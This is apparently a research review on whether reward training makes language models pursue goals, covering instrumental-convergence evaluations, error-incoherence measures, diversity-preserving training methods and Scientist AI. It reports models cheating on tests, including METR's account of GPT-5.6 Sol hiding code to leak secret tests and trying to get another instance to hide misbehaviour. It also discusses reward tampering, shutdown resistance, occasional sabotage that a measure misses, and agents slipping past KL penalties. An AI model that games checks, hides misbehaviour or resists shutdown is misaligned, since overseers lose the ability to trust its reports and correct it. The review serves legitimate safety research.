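Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched goals in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each, so its indifference point can't be calculated. GPT-5 and Claude were more persistent than people, while Gemini and Qwen3 were slightly less so. Reinforcement learning was part of the training for all four models, so it evidently doesn't determine how persistent a model is. Centaur, a model fine-tuned to imitate participants in psychology experiments, tended to drop its goal even for a worse one. This is consistent with imitation producing less persistent models than reward does, but Centaur also differs from the others in its base model and data.

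### Following one model through its training

Checkpoints are copies of a model saved at successive stages of its training, so comparing them avoids differences in size and architecture. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) compares checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model. Its developers fine-tuned it on demonstrations, then used direct preference optimization, and finally used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

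InstrumentalEval is a set of 76 tasks that test for instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to want the same intermediate things, such as staying switched on or gaining resources. If reward training makes a model pursue goals, signs of this tendency might increase. The tasks cover themes such as evading shutdown, running copies of oneself and pretending to be aligned. A second language model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for instrumental reasoning, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as positive.

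| Checkpoint | Positive answers |
|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on demonstrations | 25.0% |
| After preference optimization | 38.2% |
| Reward training, step 50 | 38.2% |
| Reward training, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reward training, step 450 | 35.5% |
| Reward training, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Reward training, step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise and a later fall, but much of the rise came before reward training. Compared with the fine-tuned model, 10 more tasks were positive after preference optimization, and 16 more were positive at the peak, at step 200. Apart from that peak, the rate stayed between 34% and 41% until step 450. The fall is better supported. Between the fine-tuned model and the final one, 13 tasks changed from positive to negative and 3 changed the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least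 that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The rate also fell in a 32-billion-parameter version, from 35.5% after fine-tuning to 22.4% at the end.

The size of these changes is uncertain for three reasons. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the same answers, it agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of those from the final model but only 55% of those from step 200, barely above the 50% expected if both had tossed coins. The average score also fell less than the rate did, from 0.30 to 0.22, so part of the drop in the rate seems to come from answers that slipped just below the threshold. Finally, Alparslan and colleagues cut every response off at 1,024 tokens. If reward training made the model reason for longer, this limit would have cut off more of its answers late in training before it reached a decision, which could lower the rate without any change in the model's inclinations.

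The study holds the prompts and model size fixed, but the training stages differed in both data and method. It includes no base model, so it can't show what fine-tuning did. InstrumentalEval also measures the reasoning a model writes down, which may not match what the model would do with real tools. Still, if reward training steadily increased instrumental reasoning, the rate should have risen, and the final model had the lowest rate. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct answers to self-contained problems may only narrow a model's behavior around the reasoning that earns them, and create little pressure to seek power.

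Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, came closer to isolating the effect of the training method. They trained two open models on two sets of human or synthetic feedback, using either proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, or direct preference optimization, and covered all eight combinations. They then asked each model what a speaker would say in situations such as judging a friend's bad cake, and inferred from its answers how much weight it gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to be both.

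The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the method. This is evidence against a large effect of reinforcement learning itself, at least on how a model balances honesty and kindness. It is weak evidence about persistence, because the model only chooses one of eight phrases for each question and faces no obstacles.

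Murthy and colleagues also tested commercial models and found that instructions to be informative, kind or both changed the weights on goals more in the models than in people. Researchers comparing training methods could therefore mistake a difference in prompts for a difference in goals.

*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compared an agent's actions on the same tasks, with the same prompt and tools, before and after further training. In one programming task, the agent had to change how a program handled control characters, but an outdated test still expected the old behavior. The original agent restored the old behavior to make the test pass, while the trained agent recognized that the test was outdated. In another task, the original agent wrote a partial catalogue of 44 books, read its own file back and declared the catalogue complete. The trained agent first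 checked that two views of the source listed the same 347 authors.

In both tasks, the trained agent kept pursuing the requested outcome when something in the environment suggested a different one. But the comparison focused on tasks that the original agent had failed and the trained one had passed, so it gives examples of improvement without measuring how often training helped or hurt. It also does not show whether imitating successful runs would have worked as well as rewarding them, because it only compares the agent before and after training.

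### Splitting errors into bias and variance

The largest body of measurements on consistency comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They wanted to know whether capable models will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving like a "hot mess" that pursues no goal at all. They ran each model at least 30 times on each question and divided its error into two parts:

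error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average behavior, and variance is how far individual runs scatter around that average. Error-incoherence, the paper's main measure, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and approaches 1 if the model is almost right on average and nearly all its error comes from scatter.

For multiple-choice questions, they write both parts as KL divergences:

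error = KL(y ‖ f̄) + average of KL(f̄ ‖ f)

Here y puts all probability on the right answer, f is the model's distribution over the answers on one run, and f̄ is the average of f over runs, which they computed by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaling. The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. They asked the commercial models to state a probability for each answer, so that an unsure model could divide the probability among several answers instead of guessing one.

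For programming tasks, they recorded which unit tests the model's code passed. The arithmetic is then simple enough to show what the measure means. If the code passes a certain test on a share p of runs, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error leaves p:

| Share of runs that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
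|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Over many equally weighted tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a pass if the model tried again. This isn't what most people mean by incoherence. One advantage over the diversity metrics discussed earlier is that it compares test results, so two very different programs that pass the same tests count as consistent.

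### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, general knowledge questions from MMLU, software repairs from SWE-bench, and safety questions, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objectives.

In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer. Across Qwen3 models of different sizes, incoherence was almost the same and rose with reasoning length at almost the same rate, although the larger models were more accurate. On SWE-bench, where length means the number of actions, o3-mini had the lowest incoherence at the shortest lengths but the steepest rise.

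Models reason longer about hard questions, so difficulty could explain why longer reasoning goes with more incoherence. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question at the median length. The longer runs were substantially more incoherent than the shorter ones, though about equally accurate. By contrast, setting the models to reason more slightly lowered incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. So incoherence seems to go with reasoning that runs long without a change in settings, perhaps because the model has lost track of the problem.

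Model size had no consistent effect. When Qwen3 models were tested on MMLU, the larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose, a trend Hägele and colleagues describe as noisy. Averaging the probabilities from several runs reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of runs, as theory predicts. An agent usually can't use this method when its actions can't be undone.

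They also asked some of the safety questions without answer options and compared the replies by their numerical representations. Longer reasoning again went with more varied replies, and Sonnet 4's answer to one question about being disconnected was different on nearly every run. This kind of variance is harder to interpret because two replies that express the same wish in different words also have different representations.

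### An optimizer learned by imitation

In a further experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to copy an optimization program. The program looks for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables:

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

The lowest point is at b, and A makes the bowl much steeper in some directions than in others. From any position, the program takes a step of fixed length straight downhill. Hägele and colleagues recorded 20,000 of its runs as text and trained the transformers to predict each step from the current position. They let each transformer take 2,048 steps by itself from each of 4,096 starting points and measured where it ended up.

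Incoherence rose as the transformers took more steps. Bias and variance both fell as the transformers got larger, but bias fell much faster, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to follow it reliably over a long sequence.

The design may favor this result. A program that always takes steps of the same length can't settle on the lowest point, so it keeps stepping back and forth across it. If its final positions scatter evenly around that point, their average is right and all the remaining error is variance. A transformer that copied the program perfectly would then have an error-incoherence close to 1, despite being as good an optimizer as the program. It is unclear how much this affected the real transformers, which were imperfect copies.

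More importantly, this experiment involves no reinforcement learning. The transformers learned by predicting recorded text, the same mode-covering objective as in pre-training. The experiment shows that a model trained to imitate an optimizer steers toward a target imperfectly. Rewarding the transformers for reaching the lowest point might or might not have reduced their variance faster, which would be easy to test.

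### Disputes over the findings

The paper quickly drew criticism, most fully in RobertM's post *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. RobertM argues that error-incoherence has little to do with whether a system coherently pursues goals. By this measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 would be almost entirely "incoherent" while making hardly any errors, and a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would be highly coherent. RobertM also objects that the small transformers in the optimizer experiment missed their target because they lacked ability, so the experiment doesn't show how a very capable system with the wrong goal would behave.

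In the discussion under *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, one of the study's researchers proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for the measure and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment. The researchers still defended the measure itself. They replied that if a model's errors are mostly variance, any unintended goal it pursues will differ across instances and over time, which they considered a better situation. A model that schemes against its developers would consistently produce an unwanted outcome, so its scheming would show up as bias.

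This defense seems too strong when errors are measured with unit tests. Suppose a model sabotages one function in the same way on 10% of runs and works properly on the rest. The test for that function passes on 90% of runs, so the error-incoherence is 0.9, even though every failure serves the same end. A model that schemes only occasionally would therefore look like a hot mess, because the measure can detect a wrong goal only when it governs most runs.

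The two sides also disagree about how model size affects coherence. RobertM reads most of the experiments as showing that coherence stays the same or improves with size, and notes that for Gemma 3, another model family, incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions. Hägele and colleagues reply that the count depends on how one weighs the experiments. In a revised blog post, they describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent, and call the effect of longer reasoning their most robust finding.

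*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts that longer runs on the same question have more scattered errors but suggests that the question could be the cause. A short chain of plausible reasoning may lead to only one or two of the four options, while a longer chain could end at any of them. If so, any reasoner would show the same pattern, which an experimenter could test by having several unrelated models, or people, reason briefly and at length about the same questions.

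### What the measure could show about reward

Hägele and colleagues write that language models are not optimizers before reinforcement learning and have to be trained to act like them. Their experiments don't test this claim, because they compare longer and shorter reasoning, and larger and smaller models, but not models with and without reinforcement learning. Every commercial model they used is a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, and they ran Qwen3 with its reasoning mode switched on. The commercial models' errors were scattered, which shows that reinforcement learning, as developers practiced it in 2025, had not made failures uniform, but not whether it had made them more or less uniform than before.

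Even a direct comparison would be hard to interpret. In the earlier pass@k example, training made an easy problem easier and a hard one almost unsolvable, and the model's error-incoherence fell from about 0.13 to about 0.08. Its failures became more consistent because it almost stopped solving the hard problem, not because it acquired a goal. Lower error-incoherence after reinforcement learning might therefore be another sign of lost coverage. Error-incoherence could also rise, for example if training raised the success rate on a problem from zero to a half.

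### When the goal is the score

Some of the clearest cases of a model steering toward an outcome involve reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A model that hacks only the tests it trained on may have learned just a trick, but if the behavior spreads to situations where the trick doesn't apply, the model has learned something more general.

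*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared two models in OpenAI's o3-mini family: a baseline and a model that had learned during reinforcement learning to cheat on the unit tests of its programming tasks. Both scored 0% on the paper's main test for misaligned answers. But deception about tool use became more common during training in the model that cheated and less common in the baseline.

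Both models were trained with reinforcement learning, so comparing them separates the effect of what was rewarded from the effect of using reinforcement learning at all. Training moved the same behavior in opposite directions depending on whether cheating was rewarded. The spread from test-hacking to deception about tools is modest and can be described in two ways. The model may have learned to aim at appearing successful, or it may more often write as the kind of author who fakes results. To tell which, one would have to see what the model does when faking results no longer helps it appear successful.

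*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) concludes that fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents does not inoculate it against the wider misalignment that can follow reward hacking. The experimenters did four or five reinforcement learning runs in each condition and gave each run a combined misalignment score. They compared the runs prepared with documents to runs that used an inoculating prompt, which presents the hacking as permitted. The scores of the two groups did not overlap, which gave a p-value of 0.008, the smallest possible with so few runs. All these models learned to hack through reinforcement learning, but they differed in how misaligned they became. Similarly, in the insecure code results described earlier, the effect of training depended on whether the prompt had asked for the flaws.

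Similar behavior has made it hard to measure what the most capable models can do. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 on software tasks of different lengths to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent setup. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

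The estimate depends almost entirely on how one treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) |
| Leave out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. The cheating looks more like the planner than the habit, since the model found a different way around each obstacle and got the same result, a passing score. If the score counts as the outcome, then a model that people use persisted toward the same outcome across situations. But METR had no version of GPT-5.6 Sol trained without reward to compare it with, and it notes that the prompts in the agent setup and the wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. A more capable model will also find more loopholes, whatever its inclinations.

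METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. But a future model that cheated less would not necessarily be more trustworthy. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to instruct another instance of itself to hide evidence of misbehavior, and METR warns that further training could teach models to evade monitoring more successfully. If developers penalize the cheating they detect, a lower rate of detected cheating at a later checkpoint can mean that the model has stopped pursuing the score or that it has learned to pursue it less visibly.

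## Would preserving diversity make a model less agentic?

Most methods for keeping a model's output varied during reward training spread probability over different ways of earning the same reward. In the building with four corridors, they would turn the habit, which always goes north, into the mixer, which uses every corridor that leads out. The mixer gets out at least as often as the habit. A method would weaken goal pursuit only if it gave probability to dead ends or changed the reward for getting out.

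### Making good answers equally likely

GX-Chen and colleagues designed MARA, short for "mode anchored reward augmentation", around the condition under which two answers tie in the target. Trainers choose a threshold for a good answer. Among the good answers in a batch, the program picks the one that is most probable under the reference model as an anchor, z. Answers below the threshold keep their rewards, and every good answer x gets

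r(z) + β [log reference(z) − log reference(x)]

In the three-answer example, B and C are both correct, and the reference model gives B three times the probability of C. B is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. C's reward becomes 1 + β ln 3, or about 1.11 at β = 0.1, which exactly offsets B's advantage under the reference model. B and C then each have about half the probability at any low β.

MARA also removes differences in reward above the threshold. If C originally earned 1.1, it would still get only the anchor's reward plus the adjustment. Training then favors reaching the threshold over getting the highest score, which is a small change to the goal.

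The adjustment can also make rare exploits common. Suppose an automatic check accepts one honest answer and one exploit, and the reference model writes the honest answer a million times as often. If both earn the same reward, the ordinary penalized target keeps those odds. MARA adds about 13.8β to the exploit's reward and makes the two equally likely, provided the model produces the exploit during training. The formula equalizes individual texts rather than types of answer, so if one method of proof can be written in a thousand times as many ways as another, it gets a thousand times as much target probability.

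In the experiment where a model had to name either 1 or 2, many MARA runs learned the required format and ended close to an even split. The results were less clear in a chat experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The version of MARA with a forward KL penalty scored 1.60 on a reward model not used in training, compared with 1.32 for GRPO. Its answers varied more in wording, but its score for variety of meaning was 0.193, the same as GRPO's and below the starting model's 0.220.

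GX-Chen and colleagues also applied MARA to a model that designs drug molecules. On one task, the model found an average of 6,834 different high-scoring molecules within a fixed budget with MARA, compared with 6,569 with the standard method. But a measure of how many structurally distinct groups the molecules formed was lower with MARA, at 59 compared with 67.

### Changing the divergence

Li, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, use the penalty to make a model rehearse what it can already do. Their method, DPH-RL, first samples eight answers to each training problem from the starting model. If nearly all of the answers are correct, the problem goes into a rehearsal set, and otherwise it goes into an exploration set. The model then trains on the exploration set using reward alone, and on the rehearsal set using only a penalty for divergence from the starting model.

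When that divergence is the forward KL, rehearsal amounts to likelihood training on correct answers that the starting model wrote earlier. Training continues on these answers even if the model has stopped producing them, so it can restore a solution that reward training alone would have lost.

The main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries. Bird is a test set of the kind used in training, and Spider contains queries from other domains. The last column averages pass@k over six mathematics benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64:

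| Model | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

The two directions of KL gave almost the same results on Bird, and neither recovered the starting model's pass@16. The forward KL version did much better on Spider and mathematics, so its clearest benefit was preserving other abilities. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the KL direction, because DPH-RL also rehearses stored answers on selected problems. A version with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two distributions symmetrically, scored 62.8 on Bird with one attempt and 72.4 at pass@16.

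Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, fix the target first and then choose how to approach it. Their target is the filtered model, which keeps the starting model's correct answers in their original proportions. They approach it with α-divergences, a family that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. Each answer the model writes gets the reward

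(p(x)/q(x))^(1 − α) − 1

where p is the filtered model and q is the model in training. A cap limits very large values.

Suppose reward training has pushed B to 95% and C to 4%, while the filtered model would have 75% and 25%:

| α | Reward for B | Reward for C | Reward for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.21 | 5.25 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.11 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 0.999 | −0.0002 | 0.002 | −1 |

At α = 0, C receives a much larger reward than B because the model rarely writes C. At α = 0.999, the two correct answers receive almost the same reward, and the method behaves much like REINFORCE, which rewards only correctness. But the method can only reward answers that the model samples, so even at α = 0 it can't quickly restore an answer that the model almost never writes.

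Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on formal mathematical proofs, which a program checks. After training with GRPO, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 137 of 200 test problems on at least 80% of its attempts, compared with 90 after training at α = 0.25. But the GRPO model failed to solve about two dozen problems that the starting model had solved at least once in 256 attempts, while the α = 0.25 model failed to solve only three such problems. Models trained at low α also used a wider range of known theorems in their proofs. On one problem, all 16 of the GRPO model's proofs were identical.

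Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the divergence causes the loss of diversity, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues attribute it to the target. Part of the disagreement, as with Dymetman, is over whether the filtered model already counts as diverse. Kruszewski and colleagues leave open whether the divergence matters mainly because it changes the course of training or because an imperfect model has a different optimum under each divergence. They propose testing this by gradually raising α during training.

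### Matching rewards instead of maximizing them

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, present their method as a move from maximizing reward to matching a distribution. It adapts the loss used for GFlowNets, which are models trained to produce objects in proportion to their reward. Apart from a weight that corrects for reusing old samples, the loss for an answer x of |x| tokens is

( log Z + (1/|x|) · log [q(x)/reference(x)] − 15 · r̂(x) )²

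Here r̂ is the reward, normalized as usual by the group's mean and standard deviation, and Z is a number that a small additional network learns for each prompt.

Without the division by length, the loss would be zero when q(x) equals reference(x) · exp(15 r̂(x))/Z, which is the target of ordinary penalized reward training with β = 1/15. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for fresh samples, the expected gradient is that of the reverse KL to this target. Matching and maximizing therefore differ less than the terms suggest.

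Dividing by length makes the target much narrower. If all answers have 1,000 tokens, the loss is zero only when log [q(x)/reference(x)] = 1,000 × (15 r̂(x) − log Z), so the effective β is 1/15,000. With a right-or-wrong reward, the target is then close to the filtered model.

FlowRL raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks to 35.6%, compared with 32.5% for GRPO. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 48.4% with FlowRL, 43.3% with proximal policy optimization and 38.3% with GRPO. FlowRL's solutions also received nearly twice the diversity score of the next best method's, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. However, in a paper on a competing method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 40.2% on the same benchmarks when trained with FlowRL, below the 42.5% it reached with GRPO.

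That competing method is distribution-matching policy optimization (DMPO), which Li and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Mode Collapse*. DMPO keeps the GRPO loss and adds the average squared difference, within each group of sampled answers, between each answer's target share and the model's relative preference for it. The target share is proportional to exp(r/T), where T is a constant of about 1, and the relative preference is based on the answer's average log probability per token.

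In a group of eight with two correct answers, each correct answer has a target share of about 24% and each wrong one about 9% at T = 1. The two correct answers have equal shares even if they use different methods, so the term counteracts the more common method's tendency to become even more common. But an answer outside the group has no target share, so DMPO can help a model keep using a method it still samples but can't restore one it no longer samples.

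Li and colleagues tested DMPO on optimization problems such as finding a short route through many cities. They scored each valid solution against one from a conventional program. DMPO averaged 43.9% on problems given as text and 43.1% on problems given as images, compared with 40.1% and 38.4% for GRPO. They attribute these gains to greater diversity, but they infer the diversity from the quality of the solutions, and the DMPO model's entropy was lower than the GRPO model's.

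### More routes to the same reward

A model that keeps several solutions can be better at getting what its reward measures. DMPO is the clearest case, since its developers count shorter routes and larger groups as successes. If the reward has a loophole, the same variety could make exploitation harder to stop. Suppose developers have an independent 80% chance of detecting and closing each loophole. A model that can exploit one loophole has a 20% chance of keeping it, while a model that can exploit five has a 67% chance of keeping at least one.

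Varied models aren't necessarily more agentic. A model that draws at random from five memorized tricks isn't choosing among them for their effects. None of these experiments changed the circumstances partway through a task to see whether the model would switch methods in response.

Diversity weakens a model's pursuit of a rewarded outcome when the varied answers include ones that fail. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their method trades some adherence to the automatic check for variety. They consider this harmless for theorem proving but more worrying when the check enforces a safety rule. A strong KL penalty has a similar effect. In both cases, the model becomes less reliable at everything the reward encourages, including what developers want.

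### Replacing reward with prediction

A more radical proposal is to stop training systems to maximize reward at all. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. They begin their case for it with the dangers they see in both reward training and imitation.

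A reward only approximates what people want, and the difference matters more as a system gets better at maximizing the reward. Bengio and colleagues are especially worried about reward tampering, in which a system takes control of the reward itself. They compare it to training a bear with fish, where the bear does tricks for the fish as a cub but can take it from the trainer's hand once grown.

The reward is a number stored in a computer's memory. A capable agent that understood this could get more reward by overwriting the number than by doing what people asked. It would need to stay switched on to keep the number high, so it would have a reason to resist shutdown and to hide its plans until it could carry them out. Bengio and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, under certain assumptions, tampering with the reward is the best policy for long-term reward.

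This argument depends on what the trained model has learned to pursue. Bengio and colleagues assume that, after training ends, an agent keeps trying to maximize the reward it anticipates. But a model might only have habits that happened to earn reward, a possibility raised in the 2022 debate, and such a model would have no reason to overwrite the stored reward. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless expect that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to see the stored reward as what its past successes had in common.

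Imitation training needs no explicit reward, but the model still picks up the goals of the people it imitates, some of whom deceive others, protect themselves or seek power. A prompt can bring out such a persona without naming its goal. A mode-covering model is, if anything, more susceptible to this, because it has to give some probability to every kind of author in its data. Bengio and colleagues add that imitating humans wouldn't limit a system to human-level ability, because the system could combine the knowledge of many people, use software tools and run as many copies at once.

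Scientist AI would treat human text as evidence to explain rather than behavior to copy. Suppose a seller writes that another buyer has made a higher offer. A model trained to imitate learns to write such messages, while an explanatory model estimates whether the other buyer exists. Suppose such a buyer exists in 30% of negotiations, and sellers always mention a real buyer but invent one half the time when there is none. The probability that this buyer is real is then 0.30/(0.30 + 0.35), or about 46%.

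The system would have two parts, a world model that generates theories and an inference machine that uses them to answer questions. Its answer to a question would be an average over theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) · P(theory | data)

Mode coverage is directly useful for safety here. Suppose a theory with 95% probability implies that a proposed action is harmless, and another with 5% probability implies that it would cause a disaster. A system that keeps only the more probable theory approves the action, but averaging over both theories, weighted by probability, gives a 5% chance of disaster, which may be far above what people will accept. Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI in this way, as a guardrail that blocks risky actions by other AI systems.

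Some of the training objectives suggested for Scientist AI come from the same GFlowNet research that FlowRL uses. FlowRL applies such an objective to answers weighted by reward, whereas Scientist AI would apply it to explanations weighted by evidence. What a system learns to do therefore depends much more on the target than on whether the method matches a distribution.

### How to keep a predictor from acting

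A predictor can influence what it predicts. If it publishes a forecast that a candidate will lose an election, donors may give up, making the forecast come true. A system trained on whether its published forecasts came true could learn to select self-fulfilling forecasts.

Bengio and colleagues propose to prevent this by fixing the training objective in advance, so that it doesn't depend on the system's effects on the world. They would also have the system answer questions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. In that world, the forecast can't affect the donors. They would also exclude persistent memory, which could let the system pursue a plan across questions.

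Their argument for safety assumes that the training objective has a single best solution, the correct conditional probabilities. More computing power should bring the system closer to this solution, so it should become safer as it becomes more capable. But the guarantee holds only in the limit. A finite network will make errors, and even if it is accurate on average, it may be wrong on rare questions, perhaps including those where a guardrail matters most. Forecasts for a world without the system may also be wrong about the real world, where people read its answers.

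People could also turn the predictor into an agent, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. A user could ask it how to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. In the building, a program could query the predictor for the corridor that leads out whenever the layout changes, then follow that corridor. The predictor alone has no preference about getting out, but the two together would behave like the planner. Bengio and colleagues would rely on technical safeguards, security measures and law to prevent dangerous uses of this kind.

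### Using a predictor to restrain an agent

A less drastic approach is to keep reward training and use a predictor of trustworthy people as the reference model. A KL penalty would discourage the agent from doing things those people wouldn't do. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this can fail for a very capable agent, even with an ideal Bayesian predictor. Cohen and his coauthor Bengio also worked on the Scientist AI proposal.

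The problem comes from the predictor's uncertainty about situations it hasn't observed. Suppose it has years of data on a careful employee but none from a day when the office network fails. One hypothesis is that the employee will stay careful on such a day, and another is that the employee will do whatever maximizes the agent's reward from then on. Both fit the data equally well, so a Bayesian predictor has to keep some probability on the second, however many ordinary days it observes.

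That probability limits the penalty. If the second hypothesis has weight w, the predictor gives any sequence of actions at least w times the probability that the hypothesis gives it, so an agent that acts exactly as the hypothesis describes has a KL from the predictor of at most ln(1/w). If the hypothesis takes 20 more bits to describe than the first, w is about one in a million, and the KL over the entire future is at most about 13.9. Over 10,000 tokens, that averages at most about 0.0014 per token. At β = 0.001, the total penalty is at most about 0.014 points of reward.

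The real employee might never act this way, in which case the agent's KL from the employee would be infinite. The penalty stays small because it instead measures the agent's KL from a prediction of the employee. Mode coverage causes this failure, since the agent can use any possibility to which the predictor still assigns some probability.

The theorem makes this precise for a predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and gives simpler ones more prior weight. After an event that has never happened before, there is a policy that earns close to the highest available reward while its total KL divergence from the predictor stays below a limit. The limit depends mainly on how much information it takes to describe the event and the reward, not on how long the agent acts. No real system can run such a predictor, and the result assumes an agent capable enough to find the policy.

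Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model with reinforcement learning to look for signs of the effect. They concede that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly, but they consider the results evidence that the failure could matter in practice.

The proposed remedy replaces the principle "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The reference would allow an action only if every sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the trusted person allowed it, and otherwise the agent would ask for help. On the day the network fails, the employee might or might not be careful, so the agent would have to ask. The remedy, which is still theoretical, restrains the agent by making the reference narrower than an ordinary Bayesian prediction.
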